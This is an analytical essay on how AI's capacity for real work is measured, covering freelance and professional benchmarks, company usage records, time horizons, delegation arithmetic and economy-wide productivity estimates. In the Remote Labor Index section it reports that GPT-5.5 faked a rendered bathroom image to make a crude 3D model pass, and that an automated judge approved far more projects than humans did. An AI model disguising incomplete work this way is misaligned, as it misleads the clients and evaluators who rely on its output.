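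Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. Many involve design, animation, audio or architecture. The average project took 29 hours, but a few very long ones raise that figure, and the Chinese outlet 新智元 gives a median of 11.5 hours in *AI打工大排行* (2026). An AI passes if human judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

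*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor built from tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* and *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* give later scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives the latest Remote Labor Index score, which is for Claude Fable 5.2.

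| Test | Average time for a professional | Best score, February 2026 | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% | 86.9% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% | 79.9% (220 public tasks only) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% | 41.3% |

The three tests in the table cover different work and use different standards, so they don't form a single success curve, even though the later scores fall as the average time rises. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that AI's success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the freelancers' time increased. It reports that AI still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center, which helped develop the index, decided against calculating a time horizon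 from it.

This result supports the MIT finding with very different evidence. The projects were real, with finished files that judges could inspect, and the freelancers reported the hours they had spent on them. Self-reported hours can be wrong, but Brand and Burnham note that these matched the freelancers' pay fairly well.

The index also shows that success rates can rise quickly even when the curve is flat. Its best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by July 2026 and 41.3% in November. Over those 13 months, the odds of success rose about 27-fold, compared with about 1.6-fold under the MIT trend. Mertens and colleagues argue that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers within a year, but these scores suggest it can close much of that gap in about that time.

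Some of the increase came from better testing conditions rather than better models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first evaluations gave AI one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI that criticised the work and sent it back for changes. Employers can use the same methods, so these gains are real.

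The measured success rate also depends on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. This judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would see that it was crude.

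The 74% that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored on GDPval in February consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so the experts preferred the professional's work in the other 26% of comparisons. These results show which work the experts preferred, but not whether the model's work was usable or needed edits.

Some newer GDPval results compare AI models only with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that the model scored 1861 on a version of GDPval, GDPval-AA, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. These scores don't measure how often either model matches a professional.

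### What tests of job tasks leave out

In February 2026, two articles from Epoch AI argued that high scores on such tests would not mean AI could do the jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that all three tests give the AI one set of instructions and grade one set of results. Workers usually have to ask what a client wants, respond to comments and take account of company policy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files needed for the task, while APEX-Agents adds irrelevant documents and half-finished projects, which is closer to an ordinary office computer.

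If AI scores highly, they instead expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them to AI and checking the results. The scores they wrote about are now old, but their argument is about what the tests contain, so higher scores don't refute it.

The tests also miss whole areas of work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* estimates that GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities, and that all the tests it considers together cover 56.5%. METR similarly said that its own comparison of fields included almost none of the main skills of managers or nurses.

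Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained small. The author suggests that tests favour tidy tasks because they are easy to grade repeatedly. He instead gave AI three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | His forecast of an even chance of success |
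|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site, but with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but he would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | Copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

He thought the website would take a person several days, while moving the article usually took him about two hours. Yet he expected AI to manage the website first, because moving the article depended on operating a computer through its screen, which AI did badly. Even within one person's job, length was a poor guide to how difficult a task was for AI.

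One person tried AI on three tasks from his own job and judged success by whether he would use the result in practice. Three tasks can't show how much of his job AI could do, and another user might have got better results. But this kind of trial includes the preferences and awkward software that larger tests remove. He recommends that people in other occupations choose three tasks they do regularly, record where AI fails, and repeat the trial as models improve.

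## Success by task length in real use

AI companies keep records of the work people give their systems, so they can measure success on tasks people wanted done, which are messier and more varied than those in a test suite. But people choose which tasks to hand over and often correct the AI as it works, so the success rate depends on the users' judgement as well as the AI's ability.

### How companies sort usage records by task length

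As in METR's study of its own staff, an AI model reads each transcript and estimates how long the task is and whether the AI succeeded. An analyst then groups the transcripts by estimated length and calculates the success rate in each group. Because a model reads the transcripts, a company can process a million of them without its staff looking at users' private messages.

Users' choice of tasks can greatly distort the success rate. In the example month, AI can complete three of the administrator's twelve five-hour tasks, or 25%. If she has a good idea which three they are, she might delegate four tasks and get three good results, and the recorded success rate would be 75%. Suppose a better model can complete six of the twelve. She might now delegate ten, and the recorded rate would fall to 60%, although AI can do twice as many of her tasks.

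People also steer the AI as it works. Suppose a task has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time. Working alone, it would complete the task 35% of the time. If a user spots every mistake and the AI gets one more try at each failed step, it would complete the task 90% of the time. A classifier that looks only at the final result would record the same success whether the AI worked alone or the user spent an hour supervising it.

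Using a model to estimate both length and success also distorts the success curve. Random errors in the estimated lengths make the curve look flatter than it is, as in the MIT study. But errors in length can also be linked to failure. The classifier may rate a task as long if the AI makes many failed attempts at it, but as short if the AI succeeds at the first attempt. Failures would then collect among the tasks rated as long, and the curve would look steeper than it is.

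### Anthropic's Economic Index

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a week of use in November 2025. It used a random sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat service that mostly serves individuals, and another million records from Anthropic's API, through which companies' own software sends requests to Claude. Most of the sample used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the classifier, so the model was largely assessing its own work.

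The researchers tested the classifier by comparing its answers with a person's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial examples. They are confident that the measures point in the right direction but warn against treating any of them as exact.

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
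| Average time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which the fitted line reaches 50% success | About 19 hours | About 3.5 hours |

In METR's tests, Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the researchers had to extrapolate to find the task length at which it would reach 50%.

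Selection can help explain why both figures are higher than METR's. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas Claude's users can avoid giving it work they expect it to fail. Anthropic also mentions steering, which probably accounts for much of the difference between 3.5 and 19 hours. A Claude.ai record covers a whole conversation, in which the user can divide up a task and correct mistakes. An API record contains only one request and one response, even when they come from the middle of a longer session, because the data doesn't link them to earlier exchanges. The classifier may therefore mark an exchange as a failure when the next one would have finished the job.

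Computer and mathematical tasks also make up about half of API use but only about a third of Claude.ai use. Software requests on Claude.ai succeeded 61% of the time, below the average for that service, so the larger share of such work on the API could lower the API's success rate.

Appel and colleagues fitted their lines to averages for each type of task in O*NET, not to individual records. Fixing software errors, for example, accounts for one in ten API records, but the analysis uses only its average length and average success rate. This can hide a sharp difference in success rates between small repairs and large ones.

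API records had an average task length of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%, yet the fitted line stays above 50% until 3.5 hours. The most likely reason is that common types of work, such as debugging, succeed less often than average but have no more influence on the line than rare types. A line that gave every record equal weight would probably fall to 50% at a shorter task length.

The 19-hour figure is therefore a poor measure of what Claude could do alone, and both figures are now old, since the sample predates even Claude Opus 4.5. They still show that people were getting useful results on tasks that would take a person several hours, at least in Claude's judgement, when METR's estimate for the same model was two hours.

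The researchers also used the success rates to estimate how much of each occupation's working day Claude could do successfully. They call this effective AI coverage:

coverage = sum over tasks of (share of working time × success rate)

A task that never appears in the Claude.ai data adds nothing to an occupation's coverage. Only two of the nine tasks that O*NET lists for data entry workers appear, but one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. If a worker spent 70% of the day on it and Claude succeeded 80% of the time, that task alone would give a coverage of 56%. Microbiologists have lower coverage than you would expect from counting tasks, because Claude can't do the laboratory work that takes up much of their day.

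This is a better measure than counting tasks, but it still assumes that Claude would do as well on the tasks people keep for themselves as on the ones they delegate. With a recorded success rate of 75%, 45 of the administrator's 60 hours of five-hour tasks would count as work AI can do, when it can actually do only 15 hours of them.

### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI publishes success rates for the agents its own researchers use. The first set appeared in September 2026 in *Research acceleration*, which counts people who manage projects or build research infrastructure as researchers. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several groups of task lengths. But in the most recent six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

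Those success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear. Excluding the unclear ones gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%.

In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without intervention:

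| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the 50% horizon. If the typical task takes 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, an S-shaped curve through the October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, and the March curve crosses it at about 50 minutes. At that pace, the horizon doubles every five months, which is faster than METR's original seven months but slower than the 3.6 months reported for recent models. A curve drawn through two points could easily be wrong, especially outside the range of two to eight hours.

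The October curve has a slope of about −1.5 per tenfold increase in task length, much closer to METR's typical −2 than to the MIT study's −0.27. In real research work, then, success still seems to fall considerably as tasks get longer.

In its September report, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with the 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours in the November figures. OpenAI did not include a success rate in its definition, and it defined the intern as working under human direction, whereas the November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help.

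The time agents spend running is no substitute for these figures, because it includes failed work as well as successful work. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours, which is possible because most researchers run several agents at once.

### Better models or different tasks

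The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

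Suppose a group of researchers delegates only these two kinds of work. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 30%. If monitoring grows to half of the tasks, the rate rises to 52%, even if the agents haven't improved. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore produce an increase about as large as the one OpenAI measured.

The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. If the two-to-four-hour tasks also became harder in ways not reflected in their length, the figures understate the agents' improvement. Researchers may also have become better at writing instructions, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models.

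One way to reduce this problem is to calculate a separate success rate for each kind and length of task, then average the October rates, weighting each by its category's share of the tasks researchers delegated in March. This corrects for a shift from coding to monitoring, but not for researchers choosing easier coding tasks of the same length. A stronger test would be to give the newer model the tasks from March, with the same files and instructions.

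Kinniment and colleagues found that public models' research-related abilities, measured on METR's fixed tasks, improved rapidly over roughly the same period, so better models probably explain at least some of the increase at OpenAI. But nobody can say how much without results for a fixed set of OpenAI's own tasks.

### What Codex users ask for

Usage records can also show whether people are asking for longer tasks, whether or not the tasks succeed. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. By June 2026, 80.6% of the individual users they sampled had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. The share making a request of over eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the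 year.

These percentages are easy to misread, because they count users and not tasks. Imagine 100 people who each make 50 requests. If 25 of them each make one eight-hour request, and every other request is worth ten minutes of work, the results are:

| What the percentage counts | Share with or in eight-hour requests |
|---|---|
| Users who have made one | 25% |
| Requests | 0.5% |
| Hours of human work requested | 19% |

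The share of users also depends on how many requests each person makes. If every request has a 1% chance of being an eight-hour task, about 10% of people will have made one after ten requests and 63% after 100. Some of the tenfold growth could therefore come from people using Codex more often, without the typical request getting longer.

Codex users were also a small and unusual group. Fewer than 1% of individuals who used ChatGPT or Codex in a 28-day period used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts and almost all OpenAI staff. A quarter of individual Codex users is therefore well under 1% of all individual users.

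The growth in long requests is good evidence that people are willing to try AI on longer work, perhaps because earlier attempts went well. But it doesn't show how much of that work AI completed, or how well. A study by Baumann and colleagues, cited by Johnston and colleagues, found that open-source developers made substantial corrections during their sessions with coding agents.

### AI's share of all research work

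OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks its researchers delegated. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks without help. To measure how much of its work AI does, a company also has to count the tasks people keep for themselves.

Anthropic has an index of AI's effect on work that weights tasks by the time a person would need to do them. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

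The index doesn't show which lengths of task Claude leads. In the example month, AI could do a quarter of the hours by completing the one five-day task, eight of the twelve five-hour tasks, or 480 of the 600 five-minute tasks. Anyone who wants to know how long a task Claude can handle still needs the figures for each length.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that many people read too much into the index, because delegating a task is different from automating it, and automating tasks is different from automating the whole process. The highest level on Anthropic's scale, which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. Claude led 26% of the work, but a person still supervised it. The index therefore can't show how many hours of human work Anthropic saved.

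Google's figures for October 2026 also show how much the share of work counted as automated depends on the definition. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The first figure could support a claim that AI had automated most of Google's programming, and the second a claim that it had automated about 12%. Neither figure gives the length of the changes.

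### Naam's comparison of workplaces with benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task AI can do in practice. He compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with time horizons estimated from METR's tests. He derives these METR-style estimates from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

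For the models the companies were using, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon. Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

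The published success rates broadly support the OpenAI figure. The curve through the two October rates crosses 80% at about 16 minutes, but that is an extrapolation far below the two-hour tasks at the curve's lower end. The Google figure comes from Naam's analysis of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document in which Google describes the model. Google's 88% isn't broken down by task length, so it can't be used to confirm Naam's figure.

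The benchmark figure is also plausible. Recent models have a reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week, on METR's tests. METR's 80% horizons have typically been a sixth to a quarter as long, which would be about 7 to 10 hours. That is 33 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is fairer than 133 because it compares benchmark and workplace results for the same models.

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate, though still large. The benchmark figure of a work week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's rough October horizon of 2.2 hours, compared with 33 times in Naam's 80% figures. Quoting only the 80% figures would make the gap look almost twice as large.

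Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast from the benchmark. The curves through OpenAI's March and October figures show the same pattern: the 80% horizon rose from about 13 to 16 minutes, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The curve became flatter because agents improved more on the longer tasks. How fast progress at OpenAI looks therefore depends heavily on the success rate used.

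Naam lists three objections to his own argument. The most serious is that some real tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to use data it can't open, and a person would fail at those tasks too. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its tests, but they can be common in ordinary work.

A modest number of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible at every length, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a slope of −1.5, the 94% horizon is about an eighth of the 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of Naam's 33-fold gap, and also for the slow growth at 80%. They would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.7, because the agent would need to succeed at 59% of the possible tasks.

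Another objection is that ECI may not be the best measure for the comparison. This seems less serious, because METR's reported work-week horizon gives a similar ratio without using ECI.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable detail, and he criticises it for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to close a 33-fold gap through better models alone. Such a lead also couldn't explain the gap at OpenAI, where Naam compares how the same models perform on benchmarks and in the workplace.

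Naam's figures are good evidence against using a benchmark horizon to forecast how much office work AI will complete unsupervised. They are weaker evidence that the benchmark trend is wrong, because METR's tasks are tidier than a researcher's requests. Naam acknowledges that METR knows about this difference and has been trying to make its tests more realistic. An employer planning to leave agents unsupervised would do better to start from workplace success rates and to record how many of the failed tasks a person could have completed.

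## From completed tasks to productivity

An AI can complete a task without saving anyone time, because somebody has to explain what is wanted, check the result, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. Labour productivity is output per hour of human work, so an estimate of AI's effect on it has to count those hours.

### When delegating a task saves time

Suppose a task would take a person *t* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. Explaining the task and checking the result take *c* hours whether or not the AI succeeds, and if it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*t*, compared with *t* without it. Therefore:

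expected time saved = *p* × *t* − *c*

Delegating a task to an AI saves time on average if the success rate multiplied by the task length is more than the time spent giving instructions and checking the result. If an AI succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, delegating them saves time only if the instructions and checks take less than 30 minutes per task.

The table applies this rule to the example month, using the steep success curve with a two-hour horizon. The hand-off and checking times are invented.

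| Task length | Success rate | Hand-off and checking per task | Time saved per task | Hours saved by delegating all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 97% | 20 seconds | −15 seconds | −30.3 |
| 5 minutes | 82% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 20.8 |
| 5 hours | 39% | 1 hour | 58 minutes | 11.7 |
| 5 days | 20% | 10 hours | −2.1 hours | −2.1 |

The administrator should keep the shortest tasks, which take longer to explain than to do, and the five-day task, which the AI would probably fail. She saves about 32 of her 160 hours by delegating the rest, although the AI can complete tasks that make up 51% of those hours. If she delegated everything, she would save no time, because she would spend 82 hours on instructions and checks to avoid 82 hours of work.

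Faster hand-offs and checking would help her more than a better AI. Halving all the hand-off and checking times would raise the saving from 32 hours to 51, while doubling the AI's horizon to four hours would raise it only to 40. The 40 may be too high, because METR expects that when an AI needs half as many interventions, its failures will be more complex and each intervention will take longer.

The time saved also depends on the shape of the success curve. With the same hand-off and checking times, the saving would be 49 hours under the flat curve from the MIT study, with over two-thirds of it coming from the five-hour and five-day tasks. But the AI in that study was given complete written briefs, and writing such a brief for a week's work could easily take longer than the hand-off time allowed here.

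Real data on hand-off and checking times are hard to find. According to METR, a researcher would need detailed software logs or screen recordings to convert a time horizon into a speed-up, because the conversion depends on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and working by hand.

The rule is too pessimistic when a failed result is still useful. In METR's 2025 study of open-source software tasks, none of the solutions that reviewers checked was ready to use, but fixing one would have taken about 36 minutes less than doing the task by hand. Delegating would therefore have saved time if writing the instructions and checking the solution took less than about 36 minutes.

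It is too optimistic when mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose someone can pay a supplier in five minutes or delegate the payment to an AI in 30 seconds. Nobody checks the AI's payments, and a wrong one takes four hours to sort out. Delegating saves four and a half minutes per payment, so the AI has to be right about 98% of the time to break even. METR gives the same figure, 98% or more, for some tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

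### The ceiling set by the remaining work

Even if AI did some tasks perfectly and they needed no instructions or checking, the remaining work would limit the gain. If those tasks make up a share *s* of working hours, output per hour can rise to at most 1 / (1 − *s*) times its old level. For the example month, the limits are:

| Tasks that no longer take any human time | Hours left | Highest possible output per hour |
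|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 seconds | 150 | 1.07 times |
| Up to 5 minutes | 100 | 1.6 times |
| Up to 5 hours | 40 | 4 times |

In the top row, AI has taken over 92% of the administrator's tasks by number, but her output per hour can rise by only 7%. In the bottom row, she has only the five-day conference left and could organise four in a month. If her employer wants just one, her productivity rises fourfold only if she works fewer hours or finds other equally valuable work.

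### Bottlenecks between tasks

Adding up saved hours also assumes that people can use the time wherever it is needed. Suppose an office drafts contracts, and its one lawyer can review five a day. If AI lets the drafters work ten times as fast, the office still sends out five contracts a day, and more drafts wait for review. Economists call the lawyer's review a weak link, meaning a step that limits total output however fast the other steps become.

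Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who uses AI to write reports but still has to travel to each property and inspect it. As report-writing gets faster, travel and inspection take up more of the inspector's day, and further improvements in report-writing matter less.

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, published in 1993, deals with quality instead of speed. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the value of a product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

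If a conference has ten essential parts, each with a 90% chance of going well, the chance that all ten go well is 0.9^10, or 35%. Making one part perfect raises this to only 39%. But if AI has already made the other nine perfect, making the last part perfect raises the chance of success from 90% to 100%. Good AI can therefore make the remaining human work more valuable. But if a person gets the last part right only half the time, no improvement in the other nine can raise the chance of success above 50%.

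### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

Most forecasts of AI's effect on national productivity use a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's costs in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 30%, and those tasks account for 10% of costs in the economy, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 3%. TFP is output relative to labour and capital together. Multiplying the two percentages applies a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how improvements in individual parts of an economy add up. Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP, because firms also invest in new equipment.

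The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known use of the formula in a 2024 paper. He used the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* to estimate that about 20% of work is exposed to AI, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. From experiments with writers and customer-service staff, he estimated that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by an average of 27%, and their total cost by about 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71%.

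Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about Acemoglu's paper, warns that 0.71% is the gain over the whole decade, or 0.07% a year. The blogger would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. Acemoglu lowered his estimate to less than 0.55% over the decade because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no clear measure of success to learn from.

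In the main replies, researchers either change the formula's inputs or argue that it leaves out too much. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of about 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his figure. They got 0.8 to 1.3 points by comparing AI with past technological revolutions. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study that also models how industries supply one another, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity.

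*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones, especially faster research. If AI helps scientists invent things sooner, productivity could keep growing faster long after firms have automated the affected tasks. This is a strong objection to treating 0.71% as a limit, but a weaker one to using it as an estimate of the gains from cheaper office tasks.

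Haskel and Corrado note that published forecasts of AI's effect on labour productivity growth range from 0.12 percentage points a year (Acemoglu's) to 3.5, and that most come from adding up tasks. They instead use a method based on investment in software, research and other non-physical assets. According to MS2Discovery's announcement of a talk by Haskel, their central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Their method is very different and its result is near the middle of the range, which is some reason to doubt both ends.

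### Why Anthropic's estimate is 15 times higher

Anthropic used a similar formula in November 2025 and estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate. The calculation uses Claude's estimates of the time AI saved in 100,000 Claude conversations, which averaged about 80% per task. It assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve, so Anthropic presents it as an exercise and not a forecast.

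The table puts both estimates in terms of labour productivity. The 11% is a rough back-calculation from Anthropic's other figures.

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | About 11% |
| Labour saved on affected tasks | 27% | About 80% |
| Gain the formula counts for those tasks | 27% | 161% |
| Total gain over ten years | 1.2% | 18% |
| Gain per year | 0.12 points | 1.8 points |

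The two estimates of the share of work affected differ by a factor of about two and a half, so most of the gap in the results comes from the gain on each task. Combining Anthropic's share with Acemoglu's 27% gain per task would give only 0.3 points a year. Acemoglu's share now looks low for a ten-year forecast, given how much work people already bring to Claude. But his 27% is closer than Anthropic's 80% to the results of controlled trials. Anthropic lists trials with savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some in which AI slowed people down. Its 80% figure leaves out the time users spend correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends.

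The 161% is the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.61, because Anthropic counts a task that takes a fifth of the time as letting a worker do five times as much of it. This makes sense if the extra output is useful. If people instead do the same amount of work and save 80% of the time, the gain is about 11% × 80%, or 9% over ten years, which is 0.9 percentage points a year.

Appel and colleagues revised the estimate in January 2026. To account for failures, they multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate. They also tested the effect of bottlenecks by varying the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 1, the result is the original estimate. Below 1, the tasks that AI speeds up least limit the gain for the whole job.

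| Added percentage points of labour productivity growth per year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Counting failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| With bottlenecks (elasticity of 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Counting failures, with bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An elasticity of 0.5 is a less gloomy assumption than it may sound. In the formula that Appel and colleagues used, it amounts to dividing the old working time by the new one, which is also how the ceiling for the example month is calculated. For models of late 2025 and people who keep doing the same mix of work, the bottom row is therefore a more natural starting point than the 1.8 points in the headline. At an elasticity of 1.5, where workers can concentrate on whatever AI speeds up most, the estimate before counting failures rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

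The estimate also depends on which tasks the researchers include. The January report's figure of 1.8 points covers only task types that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including types that appeared as few as 15 times would raise it to about 5 points. Appel and colleagues say they chose the cut-off because it reproduced Anthropic's earlier result, so the agreement between the two reports doesn't confirm either.

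### Why hour-long horizons had not automated hour-long work

In 2025, when the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why AI had not automated more hour-long work. Most emails take far less than an hour, yet billions of people still write their own. People may have been underusing AI, but Ho thought three limits of AI itself mattered more: its horizons covered a narrow range of work, it was unreliable, and real tasks were hard to separate from their context.

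The narrow range of work explains less than it did. Ho pointed out that by some estimates people can do only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely, and that fewer still involve software. Since then, the MIT study and the Remote Labor Index have shown AI succeeding at a lot of work outside software. AI is still more limited at physical work. In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

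Reliability is still a problem, though models can now do longer tasks before it becomes one. Ho estimated that a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%. The same calculation for a model with a 40-hour horizon gives about 24 minutes, long enough for most emails. But that assumes real work is as tidy as METR's tests. OpenAI's workplace figures suggest a horizon of only about 16 minutes at 80% success, so an employer who needs 99% could delegate very little of that work without checking it.

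A fixed target of 99% may be unfair to AI, because people fail too. Epoch AI notes that the people METR timed succeeded at nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI's success rate with people's at each task length, and on that basis projects that AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. But METR's human failure rates are probably too high to be a fair yardstick, so an employer should compare AI with the person who now does the work.

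Ho's point about context has held up best. He went through emails he had received and listed what an AI would need to know to answer them, however well it wrote. To reply to a job offer, it would need to know whether he wanted the job and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what he and the sender had said in person.

More recent results fit this explanation. Length mattered little in the MIT study, which supplied all the context, while OpenAI's agents often needed help with long tasks in real projects. In the delegation rule, missing context raises the hand-off time. If a ten-minute email takes eight minutes to explain, an AI that writes it well 80% of the time saves no time on average.

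### Trials with software developers

The best way to measure the time AI saves is to randomly assign when people may use it. Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers didn't notice the slowdown, and overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

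The delegation rule can help explain this. Suppose a repair takes 20 minutes for a developer who knows the code and two hours for a newcomer. An AI with a two-hour horizon, based on newcomers' times, would succeed at the repair about half the time, so delegating it saves the developer at most ten minutes on average. If writing the instructions and reading the AI's code take 15 minutes, she loses at least five minutes on average. The rule is hardest to satisfy for experts working on their own projects.

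METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Besides the developers who refused to work without AI, between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to estimate the time spent on each task. The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is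 believable, but the trial can't measure its size.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might count it as a huge speed-up when AI lets her build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, even though she wouldn't have built it without AI.

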